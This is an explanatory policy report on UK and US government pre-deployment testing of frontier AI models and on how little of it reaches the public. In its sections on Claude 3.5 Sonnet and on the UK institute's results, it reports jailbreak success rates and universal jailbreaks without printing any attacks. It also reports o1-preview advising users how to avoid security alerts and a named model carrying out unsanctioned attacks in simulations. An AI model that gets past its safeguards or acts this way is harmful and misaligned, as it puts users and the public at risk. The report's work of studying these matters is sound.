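# Pre-deployment testing agreements with the UK and US AI institutes, and whether they can replace public disclosure

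## What the testing agreements are and what they might replace

Under a pre-deployment testing agreement, an AI company voluntarily lets government specialists examine a new model before the public can use it. These agreements cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The best-known testers are Britain's AI Security Institute (the UK institute) and a smaller American counterpart in the US Commerce Department (the US institute). Their staff look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also look for weaknesses in the safeguards (training, filters and monitoring) that should stop the model from giving such help.

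The agreements matter for public disclosure because they give a company somewhere else to report bad news. A company that discovers something worrying about a model can publish it, usually in the system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Or it can tell a government institute and leave the system card vague. The institute then learns about the risk in place of the people who would bear it. How much this helps them depends a good deal on what the institute can do with the information.

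### Two institutes and their powers

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month it hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, explained the change in a written ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He wrote that the new name better fitted the team's work, which had always focused on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said other parts of the department handled bias and discrimination.

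In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government broke up that department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AI policy and dealings with the institute went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). In a briefing to its members on the changes, the British Society for Immunology listed the institute itself among the things that would move. The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the chancellor promised it a further £120 million, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not specify over how many years.

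The US institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that has worked on measurement and technical standards for more than 120 years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House removed one director in April 2026 after four days, the next resigned within months, and in November the head of NIST was also serving as acting director. By then the institute's place in government was also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report that the administration planned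 to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House.

Published figures for the American budget differ because they count different money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy, gives about $15 million for 2026 and puts the UK institute's budget at almost six times as much. Congress appropriates $10 million, and in 2026 the institute could also use half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, the British budget of £66 million is about $89 million, which is 5.9 times $15 million, matching Transformer's ratio, and 8.9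 times $10 million. Without the loan, the American budget is therefore closer to a ninth of the British one than to an eighth, a gap that rounding or an older exchange rate would explain. Since the loan runs out, $10 million is the better guide to what the US institute can count on. Transformer also reports that the UK institute has more than three times the staff.

Neither body is a regulator. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, the UK institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and only legislation could give it one. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute sees a model before release, that it hears about incidents, or that anyone acts when the public and company assessments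 of a model's safety differ. The committee also counts the lack of any power to restrict or halt a deployment among the gaps in British law.

The UK's AI Security Institute has not presented itself as a future regulator. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it disclaimed any attempt to mandate requirements for developers. In April 2026, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, similarly said that the institute builds an evidence base to inform government decisions, in an answer that Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces. The US institute's position is even weaker. No statute sets out its responsibilities, and according to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to it.

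A tester that relies on a company's goodwill can also lose access for reasons unrelated to either of them. In September 2026, according to press reports that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite, the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had completed their own reviews. The institute had no legal means of demanding access, which resumed after 17 days.

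### How a test runs

A test starts with the company's decision to grant access, usually under a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement on how two parties will cooperate that is normally not legally binding. For example, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* explains that the memoranda the US institute signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 provide for access to major new models both before and after release. Because the tester cannot compel the company to do anything, the company in effect controls when access begins, and so how long the tester has before launch.

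The company also controls which version of the model it hands over. It may provide the version customers will get or one with reduced safeguards, which lets testers measure what the model can do, including things it would normally refuse. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still be able to give dangerous answers if somebody finds a way around the refusals. Testing a version that refuses less gives some idea of how dangerous those answers would be.

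Next, the testers give the model tasks. For hacking, they might put it in a practice network with known flaws and record how far it gets. For biology, they might ask troubleshooting questions that come up in a laboratory and have specialists score the answers. To test safeguards, they look for wording that makes the model comply with a request it should refuse. The AI Security Institute also studies whether models can do AI research on their own, copy themselves, manipulate people or evade attempts to control them. The institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. Outsiders can therefore learn quite a lot about how such tests work in general without learning how a particular model did.

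The testers then report to the company first. When the US institute signed its memoranda, it planned to work closely with the UK institute to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements. The testers may also share findings with officials, since part of the UK institute's job is to inform policymakers in Britain and allied governments. The public sees the findings only if someone decides to publish them.

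The company decides how to respond to a finding. It can retrain the model, add a filter, postpone the launch, or judge the finding minor and release the model even if the tester considers it unsafe. The UK institute accurately describes its own role as supporting companies' "safety-related decisions".

### From Bletchley to Seoul

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, AI companies "voluntarily agreed", in Computer Weekly's words, to testing before deployment. By May 2024, Politico had reported that the UK institute could not get access to some developers' models. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee treated any refusal as a breach of the Bletchley agreement. The only sanction available to the committee was publicity, which it asked the next government to apply by naming the developers that had refused and reporting their justification.

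In the same month, Britain and South Korea announced more detailed promises in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A UK government press release listed 16 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, and others joined later.

The Seoul text, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is weaker than the Bletchley promise. No item commits a company to give any government a model before release. Companies undertake to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and they should consider the results of outside evaluations, including those by their home governments, "as appropriate". They also affirm external red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, but the text doesn't specify who the outsiders are. Item VIII requires companies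 to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks, so a company could comply by explaining that it involves none.

Item VII, on disclosure, is the closest thing to an official statement that telling a government can replace telling the public. It commits companies to telling the public how they carry out the other commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". If companies have more detailed information that they cannot publish, they "should still share" it with "trusted actors", including their home governments or an appointed body, "as appropriate".

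The Seoul commitments make publication the default, and governments receive more detailed information in addition to the public account. A company that sent everything to an institute and published nothing would struggle to justify that under the text. Still, the wording leaves companies a lot of discretion. The company itself weighs the danger and commercial cost of publishing against the benefit to society, and the commitments don't provide for anyone to review its decision. Commercial sensitivity is a ground for withholding information, as danger is, although the public has far less reason to accept it. The commitments also don't require the recipient to do anything with the information.

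The commitments define a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is the United States. The UK institute, which has the larger staff and budget, therefore has no special claim to these companies' confidential details and can receive them only as some other trusted actor.

Britain now aspires to a different arrangement. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham proposed four guardrails for an international agreement. One is that both governments and the public learn about the risks, with developers open about what they know and quick to report incidents. Under this guardrail, developers who told officials would still have to tell the public. No country has yet agreed to it.

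### Adding to disclosure, or replacing it

Government testing adds to public disclosure when the public learns more than the company alone would have told them. For example, if a company publishes its own results and either it or the UK institute publishes the institute's separate tests, readers have two sets of evidence, one of them from testers with no product to sell. Testing replaces disclosure when the company gives a finding to the institute and tells the public only that an institute was involved. Both cases tend to produce a sentence in a system card that names a government tester, so they can be hard to tell apart without reading what follows that sentence.

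Replacing public disclosure with private testing is sometimes the right choice. If testers find a prompt that disables a model's refusals, publishing it before the company has fixed the problem would mostly help attackers. ABC News carries a comparison with car safety, where the US road safety agency crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. Crash-test scores are of little use to anyone who wants to do harm, whereas some AI findings are dangerous to publish. But a road safety regulator that kept its test data private could still say it had used the data to set rules that make cars safer. The AI institutes cannot offer the public this in return for secrecy, because they cannot set rules.

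The strength of the case for secrecy depends on what the company or the institute withholds. Any test involves at least five pieces of information that they could withhold, shown here with invented examples.

| What the public might learn | Example | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | The UK institute tested the model before release | Company or institute |
| Its scope | Ten days of hacking and biology tasks, on a version with reduced safeguards | Company or institute |
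| Its result | The model completed six of ten practice attacks, and testers got past its filters in four hours | Company or institute |
| What was fixed | The company retrained the filter, and the same method now fails | Company, or the institute if it tests again |
| Why the model was released | The company judged the remaining risk acceptable, for stated reasons | Company only |

Publishing the fact that a test took place is harmless but tells readers little, since the test could have been a two-day look at one risk or a two-month examination of several. Publishing the test's scope is nearly as harmless and much more useful. A finding of "nothing serious" means more if the testers had weeks with a version without safeguards than if they had a weekend with the finished product. The argument that disclosure is dangerous applies most strongly to results, but even there it mostly covers the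 testers' methods. Readers can learn that testers got past the filters in four hours without learning how they did it.

Of these items, only the reason for release cannot come from government testing. An institute can measure what a model does, but it takes no part in the decision to launch and may never hear the reasoning. Under the Seoul commitments, a company promises not to deploy a model if it cannot keep severe risks below thresholds that the company itself has set. A signatory's decision to launch therefore implies that it has judged the risks low enough. Explaining that judgment would seldom help an attacker, but it might well embarrass the company or inform a competitor, and the company could cite Seoul's exception for commercial information as a reason to withhold the explanation.

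### Four questions to ask of any case

Anyone judging a particular test, or a particular claim that testing has made a model safe, can ask:

1. Who learned what, and when?
2. Could they act on it?
3. What did the public learn?
4. Could anyone outside check it?

Timing matters because a warning just before a launch leaves little time to fix anything. Acting on a warning also takes more than influence. The UK institute's chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, which surely helps the institute get a hearing in government, but that access does not enable it to stop a release.

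A recent letter shows how the answers can differ. At the end of November 2026, the UK institute's directors wrote to Burnham about the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof the methods will work for more powerful systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The letter does well on the first two questions because it went to a head of government, who can propose laws and open negotiations. The public also got to read it, on 30 November, because Burnham asked the institute to publish it.

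Outside checking is harder to get, even for Parliament. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee that produced *Guardrails for growth*, complained to the institute's director about its response to the committee's July request for a meeting. According to Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the request went unconfirmed for almost two months, and the institute then offered a date during a parliamentary recess.

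## The 2024 US agreements and the joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In late 2024 the American and British institutes published long technical reports on two models they had tested before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The reports set out the tests and scores in detail, which gave outsiders a good deal to check. The US institute had obtained its access a few months earlier, through memoranda that the public has never seen.

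### The memoranda

On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced separate memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST said the memoranda provided for access to major new models and for joint research on how to evaluate models' abilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. Both companies had already accepted voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had obtained from 16 firms. The memoranda went further than those commitments by letting government staff review the models, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the agreements came during a growing push for binding rules, including a controversial California bill.

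The US institute was partly following the UK institute's lead. The two had signed a partnership in April 2024. By the time Anthropic launched the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, the UK institute had tested it and shared the results with the US institute, according to an Anthropic post quoted by MeriTalk.

NIST would not release the memoranda, and a spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. Neither text appears to have become public since, and the parties renegotiated the agreements in 2026. By contrast, the Department of Energy (2024) posted a memorandum on AI that it had signed with the Commerce Department, covering visits, exchanges of information and possible joint research. That memorandum involved no company's secrets, so the comparison is limited, but NIST could presumably have blacked out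 the sensitive terms and released the rest. This kind of secrecy has continued since the Biden administration. In August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary testing framework without disclosing the document, according to Wang's (2026) *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

Without the texts of the agreements, outsiders can't tell how long before a launch a company was supposed to hand over a model, which version it had to provide, or whether it could edit or veto a report. The public announcement covers none of this and mentions no duty to publish. A veto would affect how to interpret the two reports that did appear, because they may be the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI were content for people to read.

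### How the institutes ran the tests

Each institute ran its own tests and discussed methods and findings with the other, which is presumably why MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) puts "joint" in quotation marks. According to the technical report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first tried their tests on practice tasks, fixed whatever was holding the model back, and then ran the full set.

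In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, meaning it could use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The testers gave it a task inside a sealed-off computer environment. The model proposed a command, the testers' software ran it and returned the output, and this repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps.

The hacking tasks followed the format of "capture the flag" competitions, in which a contestant breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. The US institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions. The UK institute used 47 tasks and had kept 32 of them private, partly to make the answers less likely to appear in models' training data. Its experts rated the difficulty of each task. A "technical non-expert" task should suit someone like a software engineer with little or no knowledge of cybersecurity, and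 an "apprentice" task someone with one to three years of professional experience in it. Models got ten attempts at each task, and one success was enough. This scoring is generous but sensible for hacking, since an attacker can usually see at once whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't.

To measure skill at AI development, the US institute asked models to improve the quality or speed of small machine-learning systems. It scored the models from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (the best human result). The UK institute set its own tasks in software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning.

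The testers compared the upgraded Sonnet with three models that were already public: the June version of Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview (an early release of o1). They compared o1 with the same three models and the upgraded Sonnet. The table gives each main score beside that of the best comparison model. These scores are for models from 2024 and are not evidence of what current ones can do.

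| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK hacking, non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK hacking, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| US AI development | 57% | 46% or 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

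Where a cell has two figures, the institutes printed both in different parts of the same report.

Small gaps in this table mean very little. Both reports used the June version of Sonnet as a comparison model, and its average on the US AI development tasks was 46% in the detailed results of the first report and 30% in those of the second. The model was the same, but the testers had changed how long an attempt could last, and the second set of detailed results lists eight tasks instead of nine. Changes like these, plus chance, produced a 16-point difference, which is larger than almost every gap between models in the table. The institutes warned that their comparisons were not a reliable ranking.

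### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The institutes tested Sonnet in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The safeguards results were the most worrying. The UK institute reused, unaltered, a jailbreak (wording that gets past a model's refusals) that it had built for the June version of Sonnet. According to US AISI and UK AISI, the new model complied with 78% of harmful requests from a public collection called HarmBench on a single try, and with 98% of them at least once in five tries. The jailbreak did not make the model noticeably less capable. Its accuracy on a set of hard but harmless science questions was 60.6% without the jailbreak and 60.1% with it. When Sonnet worked as an agent, a simple template raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 13% to 84%.

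The US institute tried four attacks, most of them public or lightly adapted from public ones. An AI grader scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how much it would help the person asking. Without an attack, 98% of answers got a 1, but under each attack at least half got a 4 or a 5. The UK institute concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined attacker, and both institutes added that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models. The institutes tested only the defenses built into the system, and a company can also prevent misuse in other ways.

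The institutes published these success rates without publishing the attacks, which appear in the report under labels such as "Known Attack #1".

Sonnet's hacking results were less alarming. Every model failed three tasks that the UK institute's experts had rated above apprentice level. The testers also gave Sonnet help on some tasks it had failed. In one, they supplied the right strategy and partly written code, but Sonnet still could not produce a working attack. Such tests are useful because most real attackers would work with a model rather than leave it to hack alone.

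For biology, the US institute used five sets of multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of practical research skills, and compared Sonnet with PhD-level experts. Sonnet did much worse than the experts at planning DNA cloning, troubleshooting laboratory procedures and reading scientific figures. It roughly matched them at reading tables and did slightly better on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use bioinformatics software. The UK institute also reported running biology tests but withheld all details about them.

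The US institute's questions covered ordinary laboratory work, and the institute acknowledged that it had not tested for knowledge of biological weapons or for help with plainly dangerous activities. The report therefore contains no direct measurement of whether Sonnet could help someone make a biological weapon. There is a good case for keeping some evidence of that kind private, certainly the questions and perhaps the detailed scores. The danger of publishing a one-line verdict, such as whether the model did better or worse than the previous version, is harder to see.

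### OpenAI's o1

The o1 exercise covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. The institutes gave no reason for this, but a plausible one is that a jailbreak test would have revealed little about the finished product. Their version of o1 lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

More of the US government took part in the o1 evaluation. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Knowledge of an unreleased model therefore spread well beyond a small testing office, including to agencies with influence over national security.

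On the American hacking challenges, o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. Its ten-point lead was only slightly larger than the standard error of each score, which was about eight points. NIST described o1 as largely on par with existing models except in cryptography. The UK institute had previously noticed that o1-preview could warn a user that a hacking technique might set off security alerts, and then advise on how to avoid them. It thought o1 could probably do the same.

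The version that the testers received also had faults in calling software tools and formatting output. The testers worked around these as best they could, but o1 still succeeded in only 24% of attempts at a set of UK tasks involving unreliable tools, compared with 73% for o1-preview. A drop that large from a newer model suggests that the faults lowered at least some of the scores. The UK institute wrote that it did not have enough time to assess the upper limit of o1's hacking abilities. This is a serious limitation because safety depends on that upper limit, and users will have months to discover what testers missed.

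In biology, o1 did about as well as experts at interpreting tables and approached their level at working with DNA and protein sequences when it had the right software. It also matched them on the 33 cloning questions when the testers took its most common answer from 20 tries. When the US institute rewrote some multiple-choice questions so that the models had to produce their own answers, scores generally fell, since some of the apparent skill had come from eliminating wrong options. The US institute said it remained uncertain how these results translated into real-world risk, and the UK institute again withheld its biology findings.

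Publishing the results lets readers find mistakes, such as the conflicting figures for o1 on apprentice-level hacking. The summary in the US AISI and UK AISI report gives o1 46%, level with the upgraded Sonnet, while the detailed results give it 36%, behind Sonnet. NIST's web summary repeats the lower figure. The detailed results refer to 13 tasks, of which five would be 38% and six would be 46%, so 36% isn't possible with a whole number of tasks. That favors the higher figure, although other percentages in the report don't fit their task counts either. If the institutes had reported privately to OpenAI, only OpenAI could have caught the mistake.

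### Publication after release

Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024. The institutes published their findings 28 days later, on 19 November, in a technical report and a shorter account, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published their findings 13 days later, on 18 December. In both cases, the institutes had given the company their initial findings before the launch.

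The public therefore could not have used either report to question a release before it happened. On launch day, people had only the companies' own documents. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentioned the joint testing. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) disclosed that the two institutes had evaluated a version of o1, but that their evaluations were "not included in this report".

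The delay probably hurt Sonnet's business customers most. For four weeks, a company could build Sonnet into a product that acted on users' instructions without knowing that government testers had found a simple template that got the model to carry out most harmful tasks. A technical report of almost 50 pages takes time to write, but a few lines about the safeguards on launch day would have told attackers very little, because several of the jailbreaks were already public.

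### What the reports leave out

The institutes said only that they had access for a "limited period". They did not say how many days they had, how many people worked on the tests, or how long before launch the company received the findings. Readers therefore can't judge how much weight the mostly unremarkable results for o1 deserve.

The reports are also vague about what the institutes had access to. An appendix to the Sonnet report shows that the US institute had a "helpful-only" version, one that does not refuse requests and that Anthropic never released to the public. The appendix mentions this version only as the AI grader for the jailbroken answers, used because an ordinary model might have refused to read them. The report does not state whether the institute also used it to measure dangerous abilities, which would be the more obvious purpose. The o1 report does not specify which protections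 were missing.

Neither report includes any of the feedback that NIST had planned to give the companies, or records any changes the companies made in response. Anthropic may or may not have fixed some of the weaknesses before launch. US AISI and UK AISI identified the model they tested as the released one, but cautioned that they had assessed a pre-deployment version and that an updated version might give different results. Customers could not tell how far the jailbreak figures applied to the product they were paying for. In September 2025, NIST (2025) similarly referred readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's own blog posts for the security improvements that had resulted from its testing.

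The institutes gave no opinion on whether either model should be released. AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in a catalog of AI agents hosted at MIT, also notes this omission. Both reports carry a disclaimer that nobody should take the results as an indication that a model is "safe or appropriate for release". The disclaimer is scientifically reasonable, since a handful of tests cannot settle whether a model is safe.

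### Publication by consent

Even with these gaps, the two reports are strong evidence that government testing can add to public disclosure. They named the models and explained the methods, and the US institute printed the full instructions it had given its AI grader. Anyone can rerun the tests that used public questions. The institutes also published results that were embarrassing for Anthropic, with figures, under the names of two governments. The Center for AI Policy, an outside advocacy group, drew on the Sonnet findings in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* to raise alarm about the state of AI safety.

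The main weakness of this arrangement is that it depended on the institutes and the companies continuing to want it. As far as anyone outside can tell, nothing obliged the institutes to publish, and other tests from the same period were not published. By January 2025 the UK institute had tested at least three frontier models before their launch, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), which DiscountMags excerpts. One was Google's Gemini Ultra, a test that was not publicly known until three anonymous sources familiar with the matter told TIME about it. Two of them said it had found no significant new risks. They may well be right, but the public had no scores or methods to check.

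Access depends on the same goodwill, as the White House's temporary request to withhold new models from the UK institute showed. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly did not give the UK institute its Mythos 5.1 model to test before release (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

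## What the UK institute has made public about the models it tests

The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 named the models and published their scores, which is unusual for the UK's AI Security Institute. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, but the titles and summaries on its list of posts up to then name only five. For the rest, the public has mostly had anonymous results, combined figures and whatever the companies chose to disclose.

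### Publication policy

In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, wrote that it aimed to publish a "select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It would keep the details of its methods confidential, because people who knew them could manipulate the tests. This worry is reasonable, since a company that had seen the questions could train a model to refuse those particular ones without making it any safer.

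The institute also restricts information internally. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes dividing staff into groups with separate access on a "need-to-know" basis. Each main AI company and each test of an unreleased model had a code name. These precautions make sense before a launch, when a model's existence may be a trade secret. Once the model is on sale, there is much less commercial reason to hide that the institute tested it.

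The institute has consistently declined to certify models as safe. In its February 2024 policy, it wrote that it did not aim to call any system "safe" and that its feedback to companies came with no warranty of accuracy. By October it had said that the science was too young to support certification. A month later its director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that the tests were not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorsed the safety of a particular model. They added that the institute could not release all its results because the results often contained sensitive material.

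A company that presents a completed test as official approval is therefore misrepresenting it. The policy also leaves the public without an official verdict, so readers need the test results to form their own, and for most models those results aren't available to them.

### Anonymous results and a count

The AI Security Institute published its first technical post on test results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, in May 2024. The post covered five models already in public use, which the institute called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The institute declined to say publicly which companies had made them, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

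The institute used 105 hacking challenges, more than 600 privately written chemistry and biology questions, and a set of software tasks. Several models matched people with PhD-level training on the science questions. The best models solved more than half of the hacking challenges meant for high-school students but struggled with those for university students. The institute also tried simple jailbreaks on four of the five models. Each of the four complied with almost every harmful request at least once in five attempts.

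The institute used the same color for each model throughout, so a reader can put together a profile of each one. Green completed fewer than 10% of the short software tasks, while Purple and Blue completed 20% to 40%. Green also complied most often with harmful requests, including up to 28% of the institute's private set when nobody had tried to trick it. Some businesses would surely have wanted to avoid Green, but they could not find out which product it was. The institute gave each developer detailed findings about its own model.

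The post does not explain why the models are anonymous. Naming the weakest model would have pointed attackers toward it, which is a fair reason to wait until the developer had fixed the problem. It is not a strong reason to withhold the name permanently, especially since the models were public and anyone could already try simple jailbreaks on them. The institute might also have worried that public comparisons would annoy the companies whose cooperation it needed, but this is only a guess.

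In November 2024 Ilott and Leung announced that the institute had tested 16 models in its first year. They listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it. The count shows roughly how busy the institute was, but not which models it tested or which of those tests took place before release. A list of the models would have been more useful, because people could have noticed when a major one was missing.

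Counts of the problems found have the same weakness. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing unreleased models. That is good evidence that the tests are worth running, but a customer cannot learn from it whether a particular product had one of those vulnerabilities or whether the company fixed it.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published a much fuller account, its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing. Until then it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, as it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It decided to publish because it believed the public needed data to cope with the fast progress of AI. The UK government also gave transparency and public trust as reasons in its *Frontier AI Trends report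 factsheet* (2025).

The main figures show how quickly the best models improved.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks completed | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Simplified tasks involved in a model copying itself | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
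| Biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above (2025) |
| Expert time needed to jailbreak a leading model for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

These results cover models released up to October 2025, and newer models have since far exceeded them. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) cautions that the results come from "controlled tests, not real-world use".

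According to the Trends Report, the institute had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system whose safeguards it tested. The report also describes a study in which people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering viruses. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet. The interval, probably a 95% confidence interval, ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the size of the effect is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear.

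The institute had withheld all its biology findings from the 2024 joint reports. By combining the results of many models, it was able to tell the public something important about biological risk without identifying the model that posed the most. This may be enough for a legislator deciding whether AI needs more attention, but it is much less useful to someone choosing a product.

### Why a pooled figure can't answer for one product

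To produce figures such as the 50% score for apprentice-level hacking tasks, the institute normally runs each task ten times on each model and averages the results. It then plots the best score any model has achieved so far. The table below applies this method to four invented models.

| Invented model | Release | Its own score | Score on the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | January | 30% | 30% |
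| Q | April | 50% | 50% |
| R | June | 20% | 50% |
| S | September | 45% | 50% |

A hospital that uses model R would see 50% on the chart, although R scored 20%. The line stays at 50% after June because a weaker model cannot lower it. The hospital could conclude that R scored no higher than 50% only if it knew that the chart included R, which it could not tell from the real report because the report does not label models or companies.

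The comparison of jailbreak times has the same problem, with more serious consequences. An expert got past the safeguards of "Model A" in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. Getting past those of "Model B" took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times the effort, and required a new method. A bank would want to know which of these models it was buying, and it could not reliably guess from how capable the model seemed. In data from a public jailbreaking competition, the institute found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

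The AI Security Institute said the report was meant to show broad trends, not to compare particular models or developers, which is a legitimate purpose. It also planned to publish regular editions, but its list of posts up to late October 2026 includes no second one.

### Reports that name a model

After the o1 report in December 2024, more than 11 months passed before another tested model appeared by name in a title or summary on the AI Security Institute's list. Reports naming a tested model then became more common.

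| Date | Model | Subject and main finding, where the summary gives one |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 | Alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking: much better at simulated attacks with many steps |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Hacking: the second model to complete one of these simulated attacks |
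| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking: similar to closed models released four to seven months earlier |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Hacking, tested jointly with the US institute: behind the leading US models |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Unsanctioned attacks in simulations: more frequent than with earlier OpenAI models |

With these reports, people can now connect a finding to a product. Some findings are unflattering, as with GPT-6 Astra, so the institute can evidently criticize a leading company's model by name. Its reasons for leaving models anonymous elsewhere therefore can't amount to a general rule against naming them.

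The reports on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are weaker evidence that the companies are open. Both models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the institute did not need their developers' permission to test them.

Each named report also covers only part of a model's risks. None of the reports in the table mentions biology in its title or summary. A reader who learns that GPT-5.5 is good at hacking should not assume that the institute found nothing else worrying. It may have tested other risks and kept the results private, or not tested them at all.

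### The terms of access

The institute has announced several partnerships with companies. In December 2025 it expanded its work with Google DeepMind under a new research memorandum, and in May 2026 it began a collaboration with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards. From such announcements, the public can learn that an agreement exists and roughly what it covers. But a memorandum on joint research may not set the terms of access to an unreleased model, and readers would need those terms to judge a test.

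Because the institute is part of government, people can ask for such documents under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The act lets officials refuse requests on several grounds, including commercial interests and national security, which are also two of the institute's reasons for withholding results.

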